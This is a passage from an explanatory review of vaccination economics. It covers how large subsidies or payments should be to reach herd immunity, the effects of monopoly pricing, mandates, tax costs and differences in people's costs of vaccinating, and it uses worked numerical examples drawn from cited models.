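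He also explains that people who could afford eradication don't pay for it because much of the benefit goes to future generations, who cannot pay today's vaccine producers. A person deciding whether to get a dose has no share in that benefit. A subsidy lets today's taxpayers pay on behalf of future generations.

The historical evidence is mixed. Philipson noted in 1999 that of roughly forty vaccines on the market, only the one for smallpox had eradicated its disease. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, agree that falling coverage against measles and whooping cough is consistent with the theory, but treat smallpox as a case against it. Vanishing demand is also only one possible reason diseases persist. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, argues that many poor countries had plenty of incentive to eliminate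 smallpox, but failed to do so by themselves because they lacked technical and managerial expertise.

### Paying after elimination

Barrett distinguishes elimination, which a country can achieve within its own borders, from eradication, which is elimination everywhere. A country that has eliminated a disease has no cases, but travellers can bring it back. The infection risk φ must then be multiplied by the chance that the disease returns while the vaccine would still protect the person.

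Suppose that a partial subsidy leaves a cost ratio of 0.1, with an R0 of 3 and a perfect vaccine. People vaccinate until the combined risk is 10%:

| Chance that the disease returns | Coverage | Epidemic size if it returns | Expected share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 63% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 54% | 23% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 94% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 0% | 94% | 0.9% |

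Making the disease less likely to return can increase the expected number of infections, because people cut back on vaccination by more than the risk has fallen. When the chance of a return falls from 20% to 10%, vaccination stops and expected infections double. The expected number falls below its starting level only when a return becomes very unlikely.

A partial subsidy cannot keep coverage at the threshold in any of these cases. At the threshold, an imported case does not set off a large outbreak, so the vaccine is worth almost nothing to any one person, however often the disease arrives. The subsidy therefore has to cover the full net cost for each new group of children for as long as the disease could return.

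The smallpox study by Bauch and colleagues describes a similar situation, with a terrorist attack in place of an infected traveller. When the risk of attack is low enough, nobody vaccinates in advance, and the option of waiting until after an attack makes advance vaccination even less attractive. But below a certain risk, advance vaccination is not worthwhile for the population as a whole either, because the vaccine would kill more people than it saved. Keeping coverage at the threshold therefore requires a subsidy that covers the full cost, but is not always worthwhile.

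A negative cost can push vaccination beyond the threshold. The extra vaccination prevents no infections in a single outbreak, but it delays later outbreaks if a government cuts the payments or supplies run out. Suppose that people live for 70 years on average and that the whole population is immune when a programme ends. For a disease with an R0 of 16, it would take about four and a half years of births before an imported case could set off a growing outbreak. With an R0 of 3, it would take about 28 years. A population exactly at the threshold would have no such delay.

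The payments can end safely only if the disease is eradicated. The United States had already eliminated smallpox when the global campaign began, and Barrett reports that eradication saved it about 150 million dollars a year in vaccination costs. He puts the worldwide benefits at about 1.35 billion dollars a year and international funding for the whole campaign at roughly 100 million dollars. He argues that it never makes sense to hold a disease at a very low level indefinitely if eradication is feasible, because a little more vaccination now would remove the need for all later vaccination.

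Even eradication may not immediately end the need for vaccination. In September 2015, an international commission certified that wild type 2 poliovirus, one of the three types, had been eradicated. The plan for the following years still included introducing an inactivated polio vaccine and strengthening routine immunisation (Patel and Cochi, 2017, *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame*). Oral polio vaccine contains live virus, and a few people with weak immune systems shed virus derived from it for a long time. *Health economic analysis of antiviral drugs in the global polio eradication endgame* (Badizadegan, Kalkowska and Thompson, 2023) identifies these people as a possible source of new transmission.

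The government cannot tell from demand for vaccination when such risks have gone. If vaccination has a positive net cost, people stop getting vaccinated while the disease can still return. If the net cost is negative, they continue for as long as someone pays them, even after the disease is extinct. The government therefore has to use surveillance to decide when vaccination should stop.

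## Is paying people to vaccinate worth the cost, and how large should the subsidy be?

Paying people more than vaccination costs them ends an outbreak, but if people are identical and the vaccine is perfect, they end up no better off on average than with no subsidy. The best subsidy exactly covers the cost of vaccinating, which raises coverage only to the herd immunity threshold. Both results include the costs of vaccination and illness but not the payments, which are transfers.

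### The total cost of each policy

Suppose R0 is 3, an infection costs 100 euros, and the vaccine is cheaper than in the earlier examples, at 20 euros for the dose, time and discomfort together. The cost ratio r is then 0.2 without a subsidy. The average costs per person are:

| Policy | Coverage | Infected | Cost of vaccinating | Cost of illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | 0% | 94% | €0 | €94.0 | €94.0 |
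| No subsidy | 62.8% | 7.4% | €12.6 | €7.4 | €20.0 |
| €10 subsidy | 64.9% | 3.5% | €13.0 | €3.5 | €16.5 |
| €20 subsidy, people stop at the threshold | 66.7% | 0% | €13.3 | €0 | €13.3 |
| €21 subsidy | 100% | 0% | €20.0 | €0 | €20.0 |

Without a subsidy, everyone's expected cost is 20 euros, vaccinated or not. With a 21-euro subsidy, everyone gains 1 euro by vaccinating but pays 21 euros in tax, so the net cost is still 20 euros. The subsidy prevents 7.4 euros of illness per person, but the extra vaccinations cost exactly as much. For a perfect vaccine, the welfare formulas of Goodkin-Gold and colleagues also give equal welfare with and without such a subsidy at every R0 for which only some people would vaccinate without one.

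A subsidy that leaves some people unvaccinated does better than one that gets everyone vaccinated, because it also helps people who never claim it. Each euro of subsidy lowers everyone's expected cost by a euro. Vaccinated people receive the money, and unvaccinated people benefit because others vaccinate until the expected cost of infection has fallen by the same amount. Taxpayers pay only for the vaccinated, so the average gain is the subsidy multiplied by the unvaccinated share of the population. This follows from the total-cost formula of Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas. A 10-euro subsidy leaves 35.1% of people unvaccinated, for an average gain of 3.5 euros per person. With a 20-euro subsidy, a third remain unvaccinated and the gain rises to 6.7 euros. At 21 euros the gain is zero because everyone vaccinates.

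The largest possible gain is the cost of vaccinating divided by R0. For a disease as contagious as measles, with an R0 of 16, that is only 1.25 euros per person, because free-riding leaves so few people unvaccinated.

A reward and no subsidy no longer tie if the vaccine works for only 80% of people. Without a subsidy, everyone's expected cost is then 25 euros, since vaccinated people also bear some risk of infection. Full coverage would still stop the outbreak, at a cost of 20 euros per person, so the reward saves 5 euros per person. Stopping at the threshold, 83% coverage for this vaccine, would cost 16.7 euros per person.

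The case for the reward is also stronger if some fears about the vaccine are unfounded. Suppose that 8 of the 20 euros reflect fear of side effects that never occur, and that the fear does no harm in itself. People behave as before, but the true total is 15 euros per head without a subsidy, 12 with everyone vaccinated and 8 at the threshold. *Strategic Individual Behaviors and the Efficient Vaccination Subsidy* (Matsueda, 2024) considers how to adjust the price of a vaccine when the public misjudges such risks. In that model, people who decide within a social group over-react when they change their minds about how severe the disease is or how harmful the vaccine is. A subsidy that is large enough in normal times could then be too small during a scare.

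### Why the best net cost is zero

Economists often compare an equilibrium with the choice of an imaginary planner who minimises the total cost. The planner keeps vaccinating as long as one more vaccination prevents more harm than it costs.

By the externality formula of Goodkin-Gold and colleagues, the total benefit of one more vaccination is the private benefit divided by 1 − R0S∞ (S∞ being the share still susceptible at the end). At the equilibrium for a given cost ratio, this produces the following numbers of infections prevented, whatever R0 is, provided the vaccine is perfect and the outbreak starts with few cases:

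| Cost ratio (r) | Prevented in the vaccinated person | Prevented in others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.66 | 1.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

As coverage nears the herd immunity threshold, a person's own benefit from vaccination falls toward zero, but the total number of infections prevented by one more vaccination approaches two. This is because the number of people infected in the epidemic is about twice the number of additional vaccinations needed to reach the threshold.

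A 20-euro vaccination therefore prevents 200 euros of harm just below the threshold but none just above it, so the planner stops vaccinating at the threshold whether the vaccine costs 2 euros or 80. The planner also stops there for an endemic disease, although each vaccination then prevents one infection rather than two.

A government that relies on voluntary vaccination has to find the subsidy that brings coverage to the same threshold. In the example, two-thirds of people vaccinate at the threshold, and identical people will split like this only if both choices are equally good for them. Unvaccinated people have no risk of infection there, so the net cost of vaccinating must also be zero. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues prove that in their endemic model, where the price is the only cost of vaccinating, the best price is exactly zero whenever the vaccine is effective enough to eradicate the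 disease.

Textbooks often recommend a subsidy equal to the externality, which has to be measured at the coverage the planner wants. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues find that the subsidy then only makes up the difference between what the vaccine costs and what it is worth to the person taking it. A 20-euro subsidy is enough, even though one more vaccination at the unsubsidised equilibrium gives other people 166 euros of benefit. A government that paid 166 euros, the externality at today's coverage, would get everyone vaccinated and lose the whole gain.

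Paying slightly too little is much less harmful than paying slightly too much. A 19-euro subsidy gives an average total cost of 13.6 euros, only 0.3 above the minimum, while a 21-euro subsidy gives 20. Any subsidy up to 20 euros, even a single euro, gives a lower total than the 21-euro one. The extra vaccinations delay the disease's return if the payments later stop, a benefit these totals leave out. But that protection costs 6.7 euros more per person than the minimum.

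When immunity fades, the threshold is a less obvious place to stop. *A New Concept of optimal control for epidemic spreading by Vaccination* (Khan and Tanimoto, 2025) models a disease with an R0 of 2.5, immunity that lasts an average of 90 days after recovery, and a vaccine that costs half as much as an infection. The model's planner vaccinates early and then stops, whereas self-interested people continue for longer and reach a higher peak of vaccination. The difference in total cost between the two grows if immunity fades faster and shrinks somewhat if the vaccine costs more. However, the planner minimises the square of the cost at each moment, which penalises short, expensive peaks, so its programme may not have the lowest total cost.

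### Which diseases call for the largest subsidy

Goodkin-Gold and colleagues find that the externality and the best subsidy are both highest at intermediate values of R0, rather than for the most contagious diseases. If R0 is low, a vaccinated person would probably have infected few others without the vaccine. If R0 is very high, the people they would have infected will probably catch the disease from someone else. The vaccine is still very valuable then, but most of the benefit goes to the person who takes it, who therefore needs little persuading.

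The endemic model gives exact values for the best subsidy. Take a vaccine that works for 80% of people, costs 20 euros to produce, and causes no discomfort or lost time. If sellers compete and an infection costs 100 euros, the best subsidy is the full 20 euros for any R0 between 1 and 5. It drops to 6.7 euros at an R0 of 6 and reaches zero at an R0 of about 6.7. Above an R0 of 5, even full coverage cannot eradicate the disease, and the remaining infections give people a reason to pay part of the price themselves.

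Seed infections have a similar effect in a single outbreak. If 1% of people are already infected and a perfect vaccine costs 20 euros, the best subsidy is about 12 euros when R0 is 3 and 6 euros when it is 10. Above an R0 of about 22, everyone susceptible vaccinates without any subsidy.

The subsidy therefore falls at high R0 only if some infections continue even when everyone vaccinates. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues point out that a perfect vaccine against an endemic disease needs the full subsidy however contagious the disease is. A nearly perfect one usually does too. With the measles vaccine's efficacy of 97%, the subsidy would begin to fall only at an R0 of about 33, twice that of measles. The simplest model's advice to cover the whole cost probably holds for most childhood vaccines.

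### When one company sells the vaccine

The results so far assume that competition keeps the vaccine's price at its production cost. A company without competitors charges more. It also has an unusual reason to limit sales, because each vaccination lowers everyone else's risk of infection and therefore what they are willing to pay. In the endemic example with an R0 of 3, the company would charge 40 euros instead of 20, and coverage would fall from 69% to 42%.

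The subsidy needed to correct this is enormous. To eradicate the disease, the price people pay must be zero, and the government has to compensate the company for giving up its high price on every dose. In the example that takes 180 euros per dose, for a vaccine against a 100-euro illness. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues calculate the equivalent for three diseases, assuming a perfect vaccine that costs nothing to produce and diseases from which people never recover:

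| Disease | R0 | Company's price, as a share of the harm | People who buy | Infected | Subsidy needed, as a multiple of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 1.1 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 0.1 |
| HIV | 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 3 |
| Measles | 16 | 75% | 75% | 19% | 15 |

The infected share is highest at an R0 of 4, where a quarter of the vaccine's potential benefit is lost. The subsidy keeps rising with R0 because the calculation assumes a perfect vaccine.

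In the British Covid-19 example of Goodkin-Gold and colleagues, competing companies selling at a negligible cost would reach every susceptible person without a subsidy. A single seller would set the price at 49% of the harm from an infection. Only 51% of susceptible people would buy, and society would get 59% of the available health benefit. The best subsidy would be more than three times the company's price. With the more contagious Delta variant, the price would rise by 28%, but 74% of people would buy. Welfare would be 6% higher because the extra contagion, though harmful, would reduce some of the harm from free-riding and high prices.

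The competitive result depends on the vaccine's cost relative to that of an infection. The paper bases its value of $2.35 million per infection on 12 lost years of life, but only people who die of Covid-19 lose those years, and most infections are not fatal. If one infection in 200 were fatal, the average loss from deaths would be about $12,000 per infection, and a $40 vaccine would cost about 0.3% of that. This is still below the limit of about 0.9% for full coverage, but more than about $65 of lost time and discomfort would push the total cost of vaccination above the limit.

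The authors suggest that, instead of paying such large subsidies to a single seller, governments negotiate a bulk purchase and distribute the vaccine themselves, as many did for Covid-19 and do for childhood vaccines. A government buying for everyone can agree on a total sum without paying the company's asking price for each additional dose. But bulk buying solves only the problem of price, and getting vaccinated would still take time and cause discomfort.

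### Limiting the number of rewarded doses

A government could offer a reward and stop paying once coverage reaches the threshold. In a town of 100,000, it might pay 21 euros to each of the first 66,700 people who vaccinate. Each of them gains by accepting, and the remaining third have no reason to vaccinate because they face no risk of infection and would not be paid. The average total cost is then 13.3 euros, the minimum. With a subsidy that exactly covers the cost of vaccination, by contrast, people are indifferent between the two choices, and the government has to rely on a third of them to stay unvaccinated.

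Without any reward, 62,800 people in the town would vaccinate. If the government limits the reward to 50,000 people, another 12,800 will vaccinate at their own expense, and coverage will be the same as without the reward. The limit raises coverage only if it is above 62,800, and it causes excess vaccination if it is above 66,700.

The government needs a good estimate of R0 to choose a number in that narrow range. If R0 were really 4, about 72,100 people would vaccinate without a reward, so a limit of 66,700 would again achieve nothing. If R0 were 2, the government would pay for 16,700 unnecessary vaccinations under the same limit. A subsidy that exactly covers what vaccination costs people requires an estimate of that cost but not of R0, because people respond to the risk themselves.

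If rewards go to whoever comes first, people will waste time queuing. A small reward or a lottery limits this waste. When people have different numbers of contacts, it also matters who gets the doses. *Policy Trap and Optimal Subsidization Policy under Limited Supply of Vaccines* examines a uniform subsidy when there are too few doses for everyone. With the subsidy, more doses go to people with few contacts, who spread the disease least, so the lower price can increase the number of infections.

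If doses are scarce and people cannot buy more, concentrating them in one place can be better than spreading them out. Suppose two towns of equal size have an R0 of 3 and only enough doses between them to vaccinate a third of their people. If the towns share the doses equally, 53% of their combined population catch the disease. If one town gets all the doses, it avoids an outbreak and 94% of the other town are infected, which is 47% of the combined population. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues show that concentrating the first doses does more good whenever each case would initially infect at least two others. In their Covid-19 example with two identical states, one state should get the whole stock unless it could cover more than 81% of that state's population. They note that the case for concentration weakens if each region has vulnerable people who would benefit most.

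Another way to avoid excess vaccination is to reduce the subsidy after people have responded to it. *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination* considers a vaccine whose cost society shares with the people who take it. In one example, a larger public share first raises coverage to a high level at which vaccination is still worthwhile for society, and the share can then fall to about 30% without reducing coverage. This could not happen in the basic model with a perfect vaccine and identical people, because each net cost above zero has only one equilibrium coverage there.

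Excess vaccination may occur even without a reward. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* finds combinations of cost and efficacy at which people overuse a vaccine that is slightly too expensive for the protection it gives. In the model of Goodkin-Gold and colleagues, however, people who pay the full cost never vaccinate more than the planner would want, because one person's vaccination never harms anyone else.

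### The cost of raising taxes

The totals above leave out the loss to society when taxes discourage work and investment. Suppose this loss is 20 cents for each euro raised. The 20-euro subsidy requires 13.3 euros of tax per head, which adds 2.7 euros to the total cost and brings it to 16. That is still less than the 20 euros without a subsidy. The 21-euro reward adds 4.2 euros, for a total of 24.2, so it is now worse than doing nothing.

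With a perfect vaccine, covering the whole cost is better than no subsidy only if the loss per euro of tax is below 1/(R0 − 1). That is 50 cents for an R0 of 3 and about 7 cents for an R0 of 16. Against a disease as contagious as measles, about 93% of people would vaccinate without a subsidy at a cost ratio of 0.2, so nearly all the money would go to people whose choice it doesn't change. This argument is weaker where coverage is far below what the model predicts from the cost of the vaccine, as it is for measles in many places.

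Fining unvaccinated people 20 euros brings coverage to the same threshold as paying vaccinated people 20 euros, but the government receives 6.7 euros per head instead of spending money. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas leave fines out of their main analysis because few governments use them, though they mention that Austria and Greece did so to promote Covid-19 vaccination. They also note the concern that fines fall too heavily on poorer people.

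### Payments compared with campaigns and restrictions

Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas compare payments with two other policies against an endemic disease. Information campaigns lower the perceived cost of vaccinating, V, for instance by correcting false claims about side effects. Restrictions such as vaccine passports place a burden, D, on people who stay unvaccinated. The government chooses how far to go with each policy, expecting people to respond with the equilibrium coverage p. With a payment m and vaccine efficacy θ, the average total cost up to the threshold is

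(V − (1 − θ)D − m)/θ + p·m,

plus whatever the government spends on campaigns and on enforcing restrictions. The first part is what each person expects to lose after receiving any payment. The second part adds the public money back in.

In this model, a government that uses only payments always pays enough to reach herd immunity. As m rises, people's costs fall by more than public spending grows, so the best payment is the largest one the model allows.

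Large enough campaigns or strict enough restrictions could also reach the threshold, but they may not be worthwhile. A campaign requires spending on staff and advertising, and each additional euro usually has less effect as the campaign grows. The government stops expanding it when another euro per head would lower the perceived cost of vaccinating by less than θ euros.

Restrictions help even less, because the burden they place on unvaccinated people benefits nobody else. With a perfect vaccine, the formula gives restrictions no net benefit. More people vaccinate and fewer fall ill, but those who stay unvaccinated lose as much from the restrictions as they gain from the lower risk. With an imperfect vaccine, restrictions have some value because vaccinated people also benefit from the lower risk.

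When the government can use all three policies, the best mix always reaches herd immunity and never includes restrictions. The government campaigns for as long as reducing the perceived cost of vaccination this way is cheaper than leaving vaccinated people to bear it, and offsets the rest of that cost with a payment. If R0 is 3, two-thirds of people vaccinate, so another euro per head of campaigning is worthwhile only if it lowers the perceived cost by at least 1.5 euros. If R0 is 16, about 1.07 euros is enough, because almost everyone vaccinates and benefits from the reduction. If the campaign stays this effective until the perceived cost is gone, no payment is needed.

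Payments have a special status because they are assumed to cost society nothing. With a perfect vaccine, r = 0.2 and R0 = 3, payments should still be large enough to achieve herd immunity if taxation loses 20 cents per euro. If the loss exceeds about 36 cents, the best payment leaves coverage below the herd immunity threshold. When R0 is 16, any payment is worse than none if the loss is 20 cents.

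The cost of raising taxes also weakens the case against restrictions. At an R0 of 16, a restriction at the threshold burdens only the 6% of people who are unvaccinated, while a payment goes to the other 94%. If raising a euro of tax costs more than about 7 cents and enforcement is cheap, restrictions are the better policy. The paper calls its result on restrictions surprising and acknowledges that it conflicts with common policies, such as requiring vaccination for school. Costly taxation makes these policies easier to justify. Restrictions may also prevent infections directly by keeping unvaccinated people apart, an effect the model leaves out.

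Payments also cannot guarantee herd immunity if the vaccine is too weak. In the model of Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas, efficacy affects each person's decision, but the equations for the spread of the disease treat every vaccinated person as immune. The herd immunity threshold is therefore 1 − 1/R0 however often the vaccine fails. If the equations included vaccine failures, the threshold would be (1 − 1/R0)/θ, where θ is the efficacy. For an R0 of 3 and an efficacy of 50%, that is 133% of the population, which no payment can achieve.

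## How large must the payment be when people differ?

If people were identical, the same payment would bring everyone's net cost of vaccination to zero, and coverage would jump at that payment, but in reality the payment needed varies from person to person. A nurse who can get vaccinated at work may need no payment, while someone who fears needles and lives an hour from the clinic may want 80 euros. To end an outbreak, the payment has to cover the cost to the person whose vaccination brings coverage up to the herd immunity threshold, which can be well above the average cost.

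### Whose cost sets the payment

Let F(x) be the share of people whose cost ratio before any payment is x or less, and let s be the payment divided by the cost of an infection. A person vaccinates if their own cost ratio minus s is below the infection risk φ(p). Coverage therefore settles where

p = F(s + φ(p)).

With a perfect vaccine and few seed infections, φ is zero at the threshold, so ending the outbreak requires

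F(s) ≥ 1 − 1/R0.

In other words, the payment must fully compensate a share of the population as large as the herd immunity threshold.

Suppose that the vaccine is already free and an infection costs everyone 100 euros. Time, discomfort and fear cost some people nothing and others as much as 100 euros, with equal numbers at every level in between. F(x) is then simply x. With an R0 of 3, cash payments have these effects, which the last column compares with a population where vaccinating costs everyone 50 euros:

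| Payment | Coverage | Epidemic size | Share with a net cost of zero or less | Epidemic size if everyone's cost is €50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 53% | 25% | 0% | 23% |
| €30 | 60% | 12% | 30% | 7% |
| €50 | 64% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| €60 | 66% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| €67 | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| €80 | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| €100 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a 30-euro payment, 30% of people gain from vaccinating even if there is no disease. Another 30% vaccinate because of the risk of infection, and 40% stay unvaccinated. As the payment rises, people move into the first group one by one, so coverage never jumps. Above 67 euros, each extra euro raises coverage by one percentage point but prevents no infections.

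The payment needed here, 67 euros, is a third higher than the average cost of 50. For a disease with an R0 of 1.5, 33 euros would be enough, whereas one with an R0 of 16 would require 94. A survey of average costs is therefore a poor guide to the payment. For measles, a government would need to know the cost of vaccination to the most reluctant tenth of parents, who are probably also the least likely to answer a survey.

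A 30-euro payment raises coverage by less than 8 percentage points, because the infection risk falls from 53% to 30% as more people vaccinate. If the risk stayed at 53%, coverage would rise by 30 points. The payment still cuts infections by half. Sadique (2006), in *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility*, repeats Philipson's warning that falling risk weakens subsidies, and says it also weakens partial mandates.

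Most of the money also goes to people who would have vaccinated without the payment. Amann and Alyousuf recommend judging a subsidy by its cost per additional vaccination, which here is about 237 euros, eight times the payment. This figure makes the policy look worse than it is. Public spending per infection prevented is about 140 euros, and most of that is a transfer from taxpayers to vaccinated people.

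### When a free vaccine is enough

A free vaccine ends the outbreak by itself only if F(0) is at least 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, at least two-thirds of people would have to see vaccination as costless or welcome it. *Modelling vaccination decisions in heterogeneous populations* (Alvarez-Pardo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for an endemic disease. It ranks people by relative cost and shows that voluntary coverage falls short of the threshold whenever the person at that point in the ranking has a cost above zero.

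They also find that R0 determines whether differences between people raise or lower coverage. In the single-outbreak model with an R0 of 2 and no payment, 37% of people vaccinate if costs range evenly from 0 to 100 euros, but only 31% if everyone's cost is 50 euros. At an R0 of 16, 86% vaccinate if costs differ and 91% if they don't. This happens because people who find vaccination easy provide most of the coverage needed against a mildly contagious disease, while a very contagious one requires nearly everyone to vaccinate, including people whose costs are far above average. At that R0, the epidemic infects 12% of the population if costs differ, compared with 4% if they don't.

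Alvarez-Pardo and colleagues tested their model on Covid-19 survey data from 11 countries and from American states, and it did better than Bauch and Earn's model, which treats people as identical. Some improvement was to be expected because the model by Alvarez-Pardo and colleagues uses the full distribution of survey answers. They used population density as a crude proxy for people's susceptibility to infection.

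### People who refuse at any price

Ma proves that for any level of coverage, there is a price, possibly negative, that produces it. The proof assumes an upper limit to how much anyone dislikes the vaccine. But some people would refuse any sum, and others can't be vaccinated for medical reasons. If these groups together make up more than 1/R0 of the population, no payment can bring coverage to the threshold.

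That limit is 33% for an R0 of 3 but only about 6% for an R0 of 16. Vaccine failures lower it further, to 1 − (1 − 1/R0)/θ. With an R0 of 16 and the measles vaccine's efficacy of 97%, firm refusal by 3.4% of people would keep the population from reaching the threshold.

Suppose that R0 is 3 and 40% of people refuse vaccination at any payment, while everyone else's costs still range evenly from 0 to 100 euros. A payment of 69 euros gets all the others vaccinated. Coverage is then 60%, and 12.5% of the population still catch the disease, even if the payment is doubled.

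Smaller numbers of refusers make the outbreak more expensive to stop, because the payment has to attract people with higher costs in their place:

| Share who refuse at any price | Payment needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | €67 |
| 10% | €74 |
| 20% | €83 |
| 30% | €95 |
| Above 33% | None is enough |

Persuading some refusers to get vaccinated therefore reduces what the government must pay everybody else. If refusal falls from 20% to 10%, the payment falls by 9 euros and public spending by about 6 euros per head of population. A campaign that achieved this for less would save money, even if the former refusers' costs were no lower than other people's.

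In practice, some people may agree to be vaccinated only for more than a government can acceptably pay. Ma warns that very high coverage could require an exorbitant sum. He also notes that most vaccines in the United States cost less than 100 dollars a dose in April 2024, which leaves little room for financial incentives if payments must stay close to those prices.

### Compulsion, free choice and payment

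Compulsion avoids the problem of finding the right payment, but it also vaccinates the people for whom vaccination is most costly. Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator concluded in 1991 that compelling everyone is strictly worse than free choice. The example with no refusers and an R0 of 3 shows how large the difference can be. These are average costs per person, leaving out transfers:

| Policy | Cost of vaccinating | Cost of illness | Total |
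|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no payment | €13.9 | €24.9 | €38.8 |
| €30 payment | €18.2 | €12.0 | €30.2 |
| €67 payment | €22.2 | €0 | €22.2 |
| Compulsion for everyone | €50.0 | €0 | €50.0 |

Compulsion makes no difference to people with costs below 53 euros, who vaccinate anyway. Everyone else must bear a cost of up to 100 euros instead of the expected loss of 53 euros from staying unvaccinated. Their loss benefits nobody, because the vaccinated were already safe. Chen and Toxvaerd (2014), in *The Economics of Vaccination*, credit Brito and his co-authors with the observation that other people's choices do not affect someone who is immune. It does not hold if the vaccine sometimes fails, since vaccinated people then also benefit when others vaccinate. Ma points out that the 1991 model omits this case.

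Taxes and subsidies can improve on free choice, as Brito and colleagues also found. In the example, a planner who knew everyone's costs would vaccinate the two-thirds of people with the lowest costs. A 67-euro payment leads exactly those people to get vaccinated, so the government does not need to find out who they are.

They add that the government can do better than this planner, because a person's decision to vaccinate reveals something about them. In a model that only adds up costs, nothing can do better than 22.2 euros, so the further gain probably comes from using what people reveal to share the burden more fairly.

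Kureishi (2009), in *Partial vaccination programs and the eradication of infectious diseases*, argues for a narrower form of compulsion. If vaccinating everyone whose cost is below some limit would eradicate the disease, compelling only those people is strictly better than free choice. This holds for total costs in the example, where compelling everyone with a cost below 67 euros lowers the average to 22.2. However, people with costs between 53 and 67 euros are worse off, and the government would have to identify them.

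No one loses from the payment in this example, even after paying the 44 euros per head in tax that funds it. People who would have vaccinated anyway receive 67 euros and pay 44, a gain of about 22. Those who stay unvaccinated pay 44 euros but avoid an expected loss of 53, so they gain 8. If each euro of tax does 20 cents of additional economic harm, the total cost rises to 31 euros, still below the 39 under free choice. The payment stops being worthwhile when the harm reaches about 37 cents per euro.

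Real mandates usually apply to particular groups, such as schoolchildren or hospital staff, whose costs may be no lower than other people's. Suppose a mandate covers 40% of the population, chosen without regard to cost. Vaccination among everyone else falls from 53% to 33%, because the mandate lowers their risk of infection. Total coverage rises by only 7 percentage points, to 60%. Sadique mentions this crowding out as one possible reason why American children below school age have fairly low vaccination rates, given that public schools require vaccination later.

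Differences between people can even create the need for a payment. Chen and Toxvaerd discuss a 1997 model by the economist Francis in which the market works perfectly without one. People in that model can vaccinate at any time, the vaccine never fails and nobody recovers from the disease. Identical people all vaccinate at the same moment, when the disease becomes common enough, so nobody is left who could benefit from another person's vaccination. When vaccination costs differ between people, some wait longer, and those who vaccinate earlier protect them without being rewarded for it.

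Ending the outbreak is also not always worth what it costs. In *The Vaccination Game*, Heal and Kunreuther (2005) calculate the subsidy that is best for society separately from the one that eradicates the disease. The two are equal in the example because the last vaccination needed costs 67 euros and prevents about two infections, a benefit of 200 euros. If vaccination costs ranged from 0 to 400 euros instead, the last one would cost 267 euros, more than the benefit. A payment of that size would end the outbreak, but the best payment for society would be only about 55 euros, with coverage at 34%.

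### Differences in harm, and concern for others

People also differ in how much an infection would hurt them. In *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information*, Amann and Alyousuf solve one model in which vaccination costs differ, one in which infection losses differ, and one in which both differ. They assume the infection risk is proportional to the unvaccinated share of the population, so it reaches zero only when everyone is vaccinated.

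This assumption has a large effect on the recommended payment. If vaccination costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 euros, infection costs 100 euros, and the risk equals the unvaccinated share, half of the population vaccinates without a subsidy. The best coverage is two-thirds, as in the single-outbreak example, but the best subsidy is only 33 euros, half as much. At that coverage, a third of unvaccinated people still catch the disease, and fear of infection provides the rest of the incentive to vaccinate. In the single-outbreak model, a 33-euro subsidy would still allow an epidemic that infects 11% of the population, and doubling the subsidy would prevent it. Their formula therefore suits a disease that vaccination can reduce but not stop.

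If people differ only in their losses from infection, they find that the best subsidy is a third of the cost of vaccinating. A herd immunity threshold changes this result too. At the threshold nobody is at risk, so it no longer matters who would suffer most from an infection, and the subsidy has to cover the whole cost of vaccinating. Because that cost is the same for everyone, coverage jumps when the subsidy reaches it. Differences in the cost of vaccinating remove the jump.

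The paper's third model, in which both vaccination costs and infection losses vary, is meant to describe people for whom infection and vaccination are both dangerous. In the numerical example, the highest vaccination cost is a quarter of the highest infection loss, and 45% of people stay unvaccinated without a subsidy. In the paper's calculation, the best policy would reduce this to 16%. However, the derivation in the appendix mistakenly counts every infection at the maximum loss, although the model lets that loss vary.

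With the loss restored, the best uniform subsidy is a quarter of the highest vaccination cost, and 34% of people stay unvaccinated. If the worst infection costs 100 euros, the best subsidy is about 6 euros instead of 16, and a 16-euro subsidy would be worse than none. Most of the people left unvaccinated would lose relatively little from an infection, and they are not the medically fragile people the authors have in mind. Anyone in the example with nearly the maximum infection loss vaccinates, whatever their vaccination cost.

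In the altruism model of Amann and Alyousuf, concern for others can replace part of a payment. Suppose vaccination costs 40 euros, losses from infection range from 0 to 100 euros, and the risk of infection again equals the unvaccinated share of the population. Without altruists, the best subsidy is 13 euros. It falls below 1 euro if half of the population cares a tenth as much about each of ten contacts as about themselves, and the average contact would lose 50 euros from an infection.

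With a slightly higher weight of 15%, the formula gives a 6-euro tax on vaccination, because altruists would otherwise vaccinate too much. This is weak grounds for taxing a vaccine. The model's altruists act as if their own vaccination would prevent their contacts' entire expected loss, although it would prevent only the infections they might pass on. The planner also ignores any satisfaction they get from helping, and the authors acknowledge that counting it could change the result.

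Subsidies and appeals to altruism partly substitute for each other in this model, since each raises coverage less when the other is strong. The overlap is small at first. In the example with a weight of 10%, altruism reduces the effect of the first euro of subsidy from 0.79 to 0.78 percentage points of coverage. A cost imposed on the unvaccinated instead makes a subsidy more effective, because both bring people closer to the point where they would choose to vaccinate.

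### Estimating the payment from a survey

Yamin and Gavious (2013), in *Incentives' effect in influenza vaccination policy*, combined an epidemic game with questionnaires about how people see flu and the flu vaccine. They calculated the best incentive for different age groups, and the highest was 57 dollars per vaccinated person. At that level, all children between six months and four years old would be vaccinated.

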